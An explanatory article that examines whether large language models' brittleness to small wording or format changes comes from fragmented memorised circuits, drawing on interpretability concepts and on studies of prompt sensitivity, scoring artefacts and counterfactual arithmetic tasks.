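# Why small changes of context break large language models, and whether fragmented memorised subgraphs are the cause

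## What the subgraph explanation claims

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. They can solve school mathematics, write programs and answer questions in many fields, yet a change to the question that a human reader would hardly notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. According to the *subgraph explanation*, this happens because a model often has many narrow pieces of computation, memorised in training, instead of a single general method for a kind of problem, and a small change of context activates the wrong piece. The explanation has no canonical statement. Several writers hold parts of it, mostly while trying to explain something else, and they disagree about some of those parts.

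### One problem in two wordings

Suppose a model is asked, "Tom buys 4 notebooks at $5 each and pays with a $50 note. How much change does he get?" It correctly answers $30. But when "$5" is changed to "5 dollars" and everything else stays the same, it answers $45, as if Tom had bought only one notebook.

Tom's problem is invented, but the change of format comes from a real experiment. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, rewrote numbers in this way in 336 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and swapped the characters' names in another 341. Their *flip rate* is the share of problems that a model solved in the original version but failed in the variant. It leaves out problems that the model got wrong at first and right after the change. On the reformatted numbers, the flip rate was 63.1% for Mistral-7B, 43.8% for Llama-3-8B and 39.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.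 These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current leading model would fail after the same change.

*Brittleness* here means a large change in a model's answers after a change of input that should matter little or not at all. *Prompt sensitivity* is the narrower case in which the wording or format changes but the meaning and the correct answer stay the same. Tom's problem with "5 dollars" is an example. If someone added a sentence about a pen that Tom looked at and put back, and the model subtracted the pen's price, that would be brittleness but not prompt sensitivity, because the added sentence changes the content of the problem.

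An *out-of-distribution input* is an input of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. A price in Roman numerals might qualify, but "5 dollars" surely does not, since ordinary text is full of such phrases. A model that fails on an out-of-distribution input may never have learned what it needed. That explanation is much weaker for a failure on "5 dollars", but it remains possible, because a problem's combination of story type, number format and length can be rare even when each part is common. Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data to find out.

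### How a transformer computes an answer

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B have 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. The two wordings of Tom's problem already differ when split into tokens, because one has a dollar sign before the digit and the other has the word "dollars" after it.

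Each layer has two parts. The *attention* part moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several *heads*, and each head works out how strongly a position should draw on each earlier position, then brings over a weighted mix. In this way the vector at "each" can pick up something from the vector at "notebooks". The other part, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), works on every position separately, through a large number of *neurons* that respond to patterns in the vector. Both parts add their output to what was there before:

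vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The intermediate result 20 may therefore appear in the text, if the model writes out its steps, or exist only in the vectors.

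Because every part adds to the same sum, information can reach the output along many routes, for instance from a head in layer 5 through a neuron in layer 9 to a head in layer 20. If each head and neuron is drawn as a point and each route between them as a line, the model's computation forms a very large graph. A *circuit* is a subgraph that produces a given behaviour. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often replace them as the points with *features*, which are patterns of activity that each stand for one recognisable thing. Inference Magazine's *The Parrot is Dead* describes a well-known demonstration in which the developers of the model Claude kept a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature permanently switched on, and Claude steered every conversation towards the bridge.

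Two kinds of experiment connect a circuit to a behaviour. In *ablation*, researchers switch off a component and check whether the behaviour disappears. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. For example, they could run the model on Tom's problem with "$5", store the activations, run it again with "5 dollars", and overwrite the new activations at a chosen layer with the stored ones. If the answer then changes from 45 to 30, some difference between the activations at that layer contributed to the error.

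### Two meanings of "subgraph"

The literature also uses the word "subgraph" for a set of steps in solving a problem, rather than a set of heads or neurons. Solving Tom's problem involves multiplying 4 by 5 to get 20, then subtracting 20 from 50 to get 30. Drawn as a graph of intermediate results, these steps form the *task graph*, and the multiplication alone is a subgraph of it. The 2023 paper *Faith and Fate*, by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, uses "subgraph" in this sense. The task graph describes the problem rather than the model, so it would be the same if a child solved the problem with pencil and paper.

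The task graph need not resemble the graph of the model's computation. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, give both for one GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. The task graph has two subtractions and a multiplication: (16 − 3 − 4) · 2 = 18. Qu and Gomes found that Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, solves problems of this type in four stages. By layer 22, the vector from which the model will produce its answer no longer contains names and story details. By layer 36, the choice of operations is fixed. The numbers arrive at layer 40, and the result forms between there and the last layer. If this analysis is right, each stage deals with the whole problem at once, and the model has no separate circuit for a step such as subtracting the eggs Janet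 eats.

In Tom's case, changing "$5" to "5 dollars" leaves the task graph with the same numbers and the same operations in the same order. An unfamiliar piece of the task graph therefore cannot explain the flip. The error depends on how the model processes this particular text.

Evidence about task graphs does not show how a model's circuits are organised. Suppose researchers find that a model solves new problems when their steps also occurred together in the training data, and fails otherwise. The model might store a separate memorised circuit for every familiar piece. But it could also have a single multiplication circuit that serves every problem, and an unreliable process for working out which numbers to send to it. If that process improves with practice on familiar combinations, the model will produce the same pattern of successes and failures. A single step in the task graph could also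 correspond to several circuits in the model. One circuit might compute 4 × 5 when the price has a dollar sign and another when the price is in words, and the task graph would still show one multiplication.

*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) also argues that most tests of fragility mix the operation of interest with other demands, such as subject knowledge, multi-step reasoning, or handling distracting details. This makes it hard to tell whether the operation itself is brittle or one of the other skills failed. The wrong answer in Tom's case is ambiguous in this way. A model would get 45 if it subtracted correctly but never multiplied, so it may have done the arithmetic correctly but overlooked the word "each".

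### The four claims

A *general mechanism* is one circuit that carries out a method correctly over the whole range of a task. *Fragmentation* is the state in which a model holds one skill as several separate circuits, each covering part of the task. *Misselection* is the running of a circuit that does not fit the problem, because surface features of the context called it up. With these terms the subgraph explanation comes down to four claims:

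1. The model holds the skill in several separate circuits.
2. It learned each circuit from a narrow set of training contexts, and the circuit works only in contexts like those.
3. Surface features of the context, such as the format of a number, select which circuit runs.
4. The error comes from that selection, so running the right circuit would remove it.

If claim 1 is true, switching off the components that the model needs for prices with a dollar sign should make it fail on those problems while it still solves the ones with prices in words. Switching off some other set of components should do the reverse. If a general mechanism handles both kinds of problem, the same damage should ruin both about equally. Real results will rarely be so clear. Two circuits can share parts, since both must end by producing a digit, and there is no agreed threshold for how much they can share and still count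 as two. Networks can also contain spare components that take over when the main ones are off, which hides the damage altogether.

A network may have room for a separate circuit per context, because features can overlap in the same neurons and a network can perform more computations with them than it has neurons. Researchers call this *computation in superposition*. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a mathematical construction for packing many small circuits into one network in this way, fixing an earlier version in which errors grew too much from layer to layer. The construction shows what a network could hold, but not what it learns in training.

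Claim 2 is about where the circuits came from and how widely they apply. If it is true, success should correlate more strongly with the frequency of similar contexts in the training data than with difficulty. A model retrained without any sums that give prices in words should lose the ability to solve exactly those problems. If it is false, the skill should carry over, so a model whose training data contained "5 dollars" only in news stories, and price arithmetic only with dollar signs, should solve Tom's problem in both forms. Claim 2 can be false even if claim 1 is true, because a model might have two separate circuits that each cover the whole task. Claim 2 is also nearly impossible to test on a commercial model, because outsiders cannot retrain it.

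Claim 3 needs something like a switch, a signal probably early in the network that differs between the two formats. Changing that signal alone, with the 4, the 5 and the 50 left untouched, should change which circuit runs. There is some reason to think that models contain such switches. A commenter on *Rotations in Superposition* points to work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that register whether a model recognises a person or thing and control whether it goes on to look up facts. According to the same comment, a single neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small does the recognising, but the lookup it controls is so complicated that researchers could not work out how it operates. However, this switch is for recalling facts, and recognising a name is a more sensible trigger than a dollar sign.

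If claim 3 is false, the same components should be active in both forms of Tom's problem, but the vectors that reach them should be noisier in one form. In an intermediate case, all the circuits may run all the time, each adding its output to the residual stream, and the strongest contribution decides the answer. "Selection" would then be a matter of degree, and the number format would change the relative strength of the contributions rather than turn circuits on or off.

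Claim 4 is the strongest of the four, and the easiest to seem to confirm by mistake. Copying activations from late in the "$5" run into the "5 dollars" run produces the answer 30, but the copy may have carried over the finished answer without the right circuit running. A better test copies activations from a different problem, in which Ana buys 3 pens at $2 each, pays with a $20 note and gets 14 dollars in change. If the copied activations contain only the choice of circuit, the model should now answer 30 to Tom's problem. If it answers 14, the copy carried over Ana's answer, and the test provides no evidence about how the model selects a circuit.

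Claim 4 would be false if the error persisted even with the circuit from the successful run active, or if something else repaired it, such as restoring a number that had lost its place. Qu and Gomes describe a roughly similar failure. In their account, the model uses one pipeline for all the problems, so it has no second pipeline to switch to, and an irrelevant clause corrupts the stage at which it decides which operations to use. Their failures come from a distracting clause rather than a change of number format, so the case is related to Tom's but does not settle it.

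Claim 4 can also be false even if the fragmentation claim is true. The model might hold many narrow circuits, none of which covers the problem, so even perfect selection among them would not help.

### Who holds the view, and in what form

The best-known statement comes from François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet (2023) compares a language model to a database that contains facts and millions of "vector programs", his term for complicated functions that map the model's vector space to itself. In this comparison, a prompt is a query to the database. When a user asks the model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the *program key*, which points to a location in the database, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are the program's inputs. *LLMs as a Repository of Vector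 Programs* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2024) quotes a shorter version, which adds that the model acquires its programs through passive exposure to human-written text.

Chollet uses this picture to explain why the wording of a prompt matters. "Rewrite" and "rephrase" ask for the same thing, but they point to slightly different locations, and so they fetch slightly different programs. There is no reason why the first wording someone thinks of should fetch the best one, which is why people try out many prompts. If models understood what people told them, he argues, this search would be unnecessary, because both wordings carry the same information about the task. (That argument seems too quick. People who understand a question perfectly well also answer it differently when the wording changes.)

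Chollet's picture is close to claim 3 and partly matches claim 4, since a better key would fetch a better program. It fits claim 1 badly. Chollet insists that the store is continuous, so a small change in the prompt fetches a program that behaves almost the same. Separate circuits with a switch between them would not behave like that. A continuous store can still produce Tom's flip, because answers are discrete and a slight shift in the probabilities can put 45 ahead of 30. But then flips should cluster on problems where the leading answers already had similar probabilities, whereas a switch to the wrong circuit could also cause errors on problems that the model had solved with confidence. Chollet offers the picture as one mental model among several and makes no claim about heads or neurons.

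A stricter version, which writers on AI alignment debated online in early 2026, treats a model as a giant lookup table in which the input directly picks out a small circuit instead of a ready-made response. Each circuit is shallow, because a text passes through only a fixed number of layers before the model produces the next token. The circuits share neurons through superposition, so a model can hold an enormous number of them. One guess, offered as extremely speculative, is at most a quadrillion for a model with a trillion parameters. Whatever chooses among the circuits must also be shallow, and must rely on features of the problem that the model can pick up quickly and in parallel. This gives claim 3 a reason that Chollet's account lacks. If the choice has to happen within a few layers, the model can use little beyond surface features to make it. Supporters also point out that models often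 tackle hard problems by trying one strategy after another, making little use of the details of the last failure.

This version was meant to explain why capable models do not single-mindedly pursue a goal. Brittleness was not its main subject, and critics objected to it on other points too. Their chief objection was that shallow circuits can be chained. The output of one circuit can determine which circuit runs next, within a single pass or across the tokens the model writes, so the whole chain may reason in a way that no single circuit does. Human thinking may also rest on crude mechanisms that become powerful in combination. Some critics added that a shallow circuit can itself be general, since small networks with a single layer have learned a correct method for modular arithmetic (arithmetic on a clock face). Others thought the estimated number of circuits was far too high, because each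 circuit needs its share of the network's weights as well as room among the neurons.

The objection about chaining seriously weakens the inference from fragmentation to brittleness. Suppose one circuit multiplies a price by a quantity and another subtracts a cost from a payment. They can solve Tom's problem only together. If the model first writes "4 × 5 = 20", the second circuit gets the cost in a standard form, and the original format of the price no longer matters. A collection of narrow circuits would then work as a general method, provided that the connections between them work. A defender of the subgraph explanation has to say that these connections fail, or that the model uses the wrong circuit at the first step.

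Tom Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a short and unfinished note, states a purely behavioural version: a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than a person's. Cunningham's example is "chmess", chess with altered rules. He says a chess player will be somewhat worse at chmess than at chess, while a typical language model will be far worse. He allows that models can solve a rare task if it splits into common ones, such as a multiplication followed by a question about the capital of Bolivia. This restates the chaining point in terms of the task graph. The theory bears on claim 2 but does not address circuits. Without a separate measure of similarity, any failure can be taken as proof that the task was not similar enough, though it would be odd to call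 a task dissimilar because it says "5 dollars" instead of "$5".

In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Rohit Krishnan (2025) argues that the model makes the wrong choice during training rather than when it reads the prompt. Many different programs can produce the same text, so a model trained only on the text will infer some program that fits it, which may not be the one people had in mind. On this view, a model could be brittle even with only one circuit for a skill, if that circuit follows a rule that matches the intended one on familiar problems but not on others. Krishnan also describes step-by-step reasoning as a search over the programs the model has stored, and says this search can correct a bad first choice.

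The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the bleakest description of ordinary models in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a self-described speculative proposal for a different way of training. He describes them as collections of memorised fragments, heuristics, tricks and statistical associations. He considers the tricks effective, not cheating, and says they work on new examples of the familiar kind. His main example is arithmetic. A model that has learned partial heuristics, approximations and some memorised answers will do well on average, and only rare, hard sums reveal that it lacks the actual algorithm. He would therefore test models on something like the hardest 0.1% of problems.

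Gwern thus affirms claims 1 and 2, in looser language, and implicitly rejects claim 4. Chollet advises a user whose prompt fails to keep searching for a better one, but on Gwern's account there is sometimes no correct circuit for any prompt to activate, because training never arrived at the true algorithm. Tom's problem seems to fit Chollet's account better, since the model answered 30 when the price had a dollar sign and so contains something that can solve the problem in at least one form.

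## Tests that change only the wording or format

A single pair like Tom's problem proves little, because the model might also have answered 45 if asked the "$5" version again. Tests of prompt sensitivity therefore use hundreds or thousands of problems with known answers. Researchers reword or reformat each problem by a fixed rule, run the model on both versions, and compare the results.

A common measure is the *spread*, a model's accuracy under the best format minus its accuracy under the worst. Because accuracy is calculated over a whole set of problems, the spread misses changes that cancel out. If a new format turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. The flip rate counts the ten answers that became wrong. Some researchers use "flip rate" for any change of answer, even from one wrong answer to another, so figures from different studies are often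 not comparable.

### Flips that happen by chance

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model solves every problem in a set with probability 0.8 on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts, and the wording has no effect at all. The probability that it solves the original and then fails the variant is

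0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

So 16% of the problems flip from right to wrong and another 16% flip from wrong to right, which leaves accuracy at 80%. Reporting only the right-to-wrong flips would make the model look brittle.

Researchers have to run the unchanged prompts several times to find this baseline, because accuracy alone does not determine it. A model that always solves the same 80% of problems and never solves the rest also scores 80%, but its baseline is zero. The baseline is the average of p(1 − p) over the problems, where p is the model's chance of solving a given one. At 80% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 0 to 16%.

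Many studies try to avoid the issue with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Repeated runs then give the same answer, or nearly so (commercial models can still give different answers to identical prompts, partly because of rounding errors). But small edits can still change the result when two answers are almost equally probable. If a model gives 30 a probability of 0.51 and 45 a probability of 0.49, greedy decoding produces 30 every time, yet almost any edit could reverse the order. An extra space might do it as easily as "5 dollars". Each edit to such a problem works like a fresh random draw. Rerunning the same prompt cannot reveal this, so it is more useful to compare an edit with other harmless edits of about the same size.

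In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions with merely paraphrasing one sentence. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. The same method did detect a clear gender bias on a different task, guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

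In two other studies, rewording the prompt changed the results more than rerunning it unchanged. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a task's progress from images. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.09 over ten runs with the same instruction, against 0.52 across paraphrases. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, rerun noise would account for only about 3% of the variance across paraphrases.

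Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked two models from 2026, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to recommend products. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of brands in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 50–61% for two runs of the same prompt and 29% for harmless rewordings, such as "top" instead of "best". More reasoning effort changed the overlap by at most 5 percentage points. A list of recommended brands has no correct answer, and the models searched the web, so a new wording may also have brought up different pages. The authors also work for a company in this market. The result shows that wording still affects the output of fairly recent models, but it is weak evidence about whether they would get Tom's change wrong.

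### From punctuation to typos

Much of the later work builds on *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts of a prompt by changing its separators, spacing, capitalisation and option numbering. They then tested ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models. The median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76.

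Some of the median spread could be chance. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each of 1,000 items under every format, the best of ten formats would beat the worst by about 4 points on average. Chance can't explain the large spreads. In one task that asked for the type of stereotype in a passage, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four types would score about 25% if they were equally common, so the model was systematically choosing wrong labels when the colons were present.

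The effect persisted in larger models, after instruction tuning, and with more worked examples in the prompt. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so the differences were not simply due to some formats being clearer. Sclar and colleagues also took chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did so about 33% of the time, as it would if the order were random. This seems to count against Chollet's claim that a slightly different prompt fetches a program that behaves almost the same. But small trends would have been hard to detect with only 250 items per format, and two formats that differ by one separator need not be close in the model's vector space.

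In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and a wider range of changes. They damaged words with typos, deletions or stray spaces, padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona, and paraphrased the question. An automated check of the riskiest word-level changes found that only 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost information needed for the answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

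| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases are the closest of these changes to what a person might naturally do, and every model except GPT-5 lost less than one point to them. GPT-5's loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The edits that damaged words were not always small. By default, the typo generator gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, which would slow down a human reader too.

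Many answers can change between versions even when accuracy falls only slightly, so the study also splits the variance in correctness into two parts. The first comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from the same question being answered correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. The second part made up about half the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. At 80% accuracy, the total variance is 0.16, so if the second part were a quarter of that, 4% of questions would change from right to wrong between two randomly chosen versions.

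Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, and say their figure for wording is therefore an upper bound. That bound can be loose. In the earlier example, a model that solves every question with independent probability 0.8 would have nearly all its variance assigned to wording, even though wording has no effect.

They also tested whether *chain-of-thought*, in which the model writes out its steps before it answers, protects Claude Opus 4.5 from damaged words. It reduced the loss of accuracy slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Writing out steps raised accuracy overall but did little on two of the six benchmarks, MathQA and TruthfulQA. The damage to the prompts also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as judged by GPT-5, and better reasoning was associated with correct answers. They conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the damage has not already spoiled it. That is plausible,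 because a model that misreads a word at the start will reason about the wrong question. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5 was shown the correct answer to every question and may have marked reasoning down for leading to a wrong one.

If the subgraph explanation is right, writing out steps can only partly help a model that relies on a collection of narrow circuits, because the model still has to get the first line right from the original wording.

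### How much of the effect is scoring

A rigid scoring program can also make a model appear brittle. If the model answers "30 dollars" to one version of Tom's problem and "$30" to the other, a program that looks for the exact string "$30" will mark only the second answer correct. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring errors account for much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and scored the answers both with the usual automatic rules and with another language model as the judge.

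For multiple-choice questions, the usual rule compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. In one of the templates, the instruction is to reply "I have chosen option B". If a scorer compares the probabilities of the bare letters as the next token, all four are very small, because the model is about to write "I". On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B under the usual rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under that rule and half a point with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the automatic rules already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

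A language model used as a judge could also be sensitive to wording, and *JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark for that problem. But Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with a second judge, and human graders mostly agreed with the first. Hua and colleagues also retested an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2. This drop casts doubt on how much of the 2023 spreads reflects wrong answers, since Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models and mostly scored them by ranking answer probabilities.

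The objection also applies to part of *Brittlebench*. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33% on unaltered questions but only 11% when the prompt was put in quotation marks. Guessing should score well above 11%, so the model was probably not giving its answers in the required form. The programming results have a different flaw. Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of coding tasks, fell from 37% to 1% when the prompt contained damaged words. The models had copied stray spaces from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run even where the logic was sound.

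The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 may also partly reflect scoring failures. In the main results, typos, missing words and stray spaces each lowered its score by 4.3 to 6.5 points, but in the chain-of-thought analysis the same kinds of damage lowered it by only 2.8 points on average. That analysis left out questions for which the program could not extract an answer. It may also have weighted the benchmarks differently, so the gap is not a reliable measure of scoring error.

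The effect persists with better scoring. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. That share was 14% on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly changed, and 48% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

These percentages make the effect sound larger than it is, because a question counts as mixed if just one of its twelve results differs. If a model would normally solve a question and each template had an independent 2.5% chance of making it fail, about 26% of questions would show a mixed result. A small model presumably guesses often on GPQA, so small changes could easily flip many of its answers. The study used greedy decoding and did not compare its templates with other harmless edits. The templates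 mostly changed the instructions around a question and the labels of the options, and left the question itself intact. So models may cope well with reworded instructions but badly with a damaged question.

### Interactions between words

Accuracy and flips reveal nothing about changes that stop short of altering the answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, therefore measured how much the words of a question contribute to the score of the correct answer, alone and in combination. An *interaction* is the part of the score that appears only when certain words are present together. Take "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, and let v be the model's score for the correct answer (the logarithm of its odds) when a placeholder hides some of the words. The interaction between the two words is

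I(green, hand) = v(both visible) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)

With invented scores of 3.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the interaction is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.3, so most of the score depends on the whole idiom being present. The interaction for a larger set of words is calculated the same way, by combining the scores for all its subsets with alternating signs. The interactions add up exactly to the model's score.

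One test question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the researchers changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template, the model switched from the right animal to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, as if the negation had lost its effect. In their case studies, 60–80% of the important interactions changed sign or changed greatly in size even when the model's answer stayed the same.

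The researchers turned these changes into a sensitivity score and computed it for 50 open models, using five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- *Fine-tuning.* Almost all models with further training on instructions and answers were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- *Scale.* Within a model family, sensitivity fell as the number of parameters grew.
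- *Dense architecture.* Dense models use all their parameters for every token. They were less sensitive than *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and this held even when both kinds used a similar number of parameters per token.
- *Worked examples in the prompt.* For most models, the first example made the biggest difference.

The first two results are compatible with those of Sclar and colleagues, who found that scale and tuning do not eliminate sensitivity, which leaves open whether they reduce it. *Brittlebench* reports more mixed results. Llama-3.1-70B lost half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B on average, but Qwen3-8B lost more than Qwen3-4B. Worked examples sometimes increased the loss. For Qwen3-8B, they raised the loss caused by added quotation marks from 16 to 27 points, although some of that may again be a failure to answer in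 the right form.

The result for mixture-of-experts models is the most suggestive for the subgraph explanation, because these models contain separate parts and a component that chooses among them. Qin and colleagues conjecture that a change of template may send the text to different experts, which would be close to misselection. However, they did not show that the choice of experts caused the unstable interactions, and an expert is a large block of neurons that need not correspond to a skill.

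All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words, while those among many words stayed volatile. Part of this difference may arise because an interaction among eight words adds and subtracts 256 scores, so small independent errors in the scores combine into an error 16 times as large, compared with twice as large for two words. It is also unclear how closely interactions correspond to anything the model computes. They match the score exactly because of how the formula defines them, and would do so for any function of the visible words, including one computed by a general mechanism. The method only involves hiding words and measuring the output, not examining attention heads or neurons.

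### Which circuit ran

Suppose a careful study found that writing a price as "5 dollars" changes the model's answer on 20% of problems, against 3% for other harmless edits. This would show how much the number format matters, but not whether the model runs the wrong circuit or uses the same circuit for both formats with a poorer representation of the price as input.

Comparing the probabilities of the answers would help a little in identifying the cause. Yang and colleagues recommend this comparison because a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change that does not show up in a flip rate. Flips on problems where the model had given the correct answer a high probability would suggest a switch between circuits rather than Chollet's continuous store. But a single circuit that received 1 instead of 4 as the number of notebooks would also give 45 a high probability. To distinguish a switch between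 circuits from a wrong input to one circuit, researchers have to record what happens inside the model during both runs, as two studies of wording failures have done.

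## Tests that change the problem but not the method

Tests of wording leave the answer to a problem unchanged, so a model that has memorised the answer can pass them without calculating. To rule this out, researchers change the problem but keep the method. If Tom buys 7 notebooks at $6 each, he gets $8 back, which still takes one multiplication and one subtraction to work out. A model with a general mechanism should do about as well as before, provided the new numbers are no harder to calculate with. A model that recalls a stored answer will fail, and so will one whose circuits only cover numbers or conventions that were common in training.

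### Addition in base 9

A more drastic test changes a convention that nearly every text follows. In base 10, 35 + 47 = 82. The units add up to twelve, which is one ten and two, so we write 2 and carry 1. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry is worth nine. Twelve is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83. We still add columns and carry, but a model that adds as if in base 10 will answer 82.

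In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use the term *counterfactual task* for a familiar task with one of its usual conditions changed. They gave GPT-4 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five number bases and told it to think step by step. To check that it understood each base, they also asked it which number comes after a given one. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

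| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Addition, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition, 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. That fits claim 2, that success depends on how often similar contexts appeared in training. Asking the model to show its steps raised accuracy in base 9 from 23.4% to 38.6% but lowered it in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%. To explain similar drops elsewhere, Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have memorised answers without knowing how to derive them, so it makes more errors when it has to write out the derivation.

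The improvement with worked examples is harder to interpret. The examples may have activated a circuit that the bare instruction did not, as claim 4 would predict. But they also demonstrate the procedure, so GPT-4 may have learned it from them.

The method also doesn't stay entirely the same. Column addition relies on remembered sums of single digits, and "7 + 5 is 12" is true in base 10 but not in base 9. A model could have one general circuit for carrying and still fail in base 9 because it uses the wrong single-digit sums. It could also convert both numbers to base 10, add them, and convert the result back, but this takes more steps and allows more errors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always make the two versions equally difficult.

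The size of the drop varied widely across their other tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the output of Python programs dropped from 73.5% to 24.8% when positions in a list started at 1 instead of 0. On logic problems, it dropped only from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. PaLM-2, a Google model, was *better* at locating objects on a map when north and south were swapped (95% versus 84%), possibly because some plotting libraries draw the vertical axis upside down. Most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that did well on the familiar version tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the models both reason and recite. All these models date from 2023, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

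### New numbers in familiar problems

Swapping the numbers in an ordinary word problem is a milder change. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. It tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell from 53% on the originals to 41.4% on the variants, Gemma2-9b's from 87% to 79.1%, and Phi-3.5-mini's from 88% to 82.1%. Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. The paper hypothesised that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

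The strongest models hardly fit this hypothesis. GPT-4o scored 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants. The score rose from 93% to 94.5% for o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first *reasoning models*, which are trained to write long chains of steps before they answer. The larger o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%, but chance could explain that drop because there were only 100 originals. For the best models, new numbers in grade-school problems made little measurable difference even in 2024.

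Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that the evidence was weak for most of the other models too. One of their targets was the claim that accuracy varied surprisingly between the 50 sets of variants. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. But if a model solves each problem independently with probability 0.82, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of

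√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 17 points, so a gap of 15 is no surprise.

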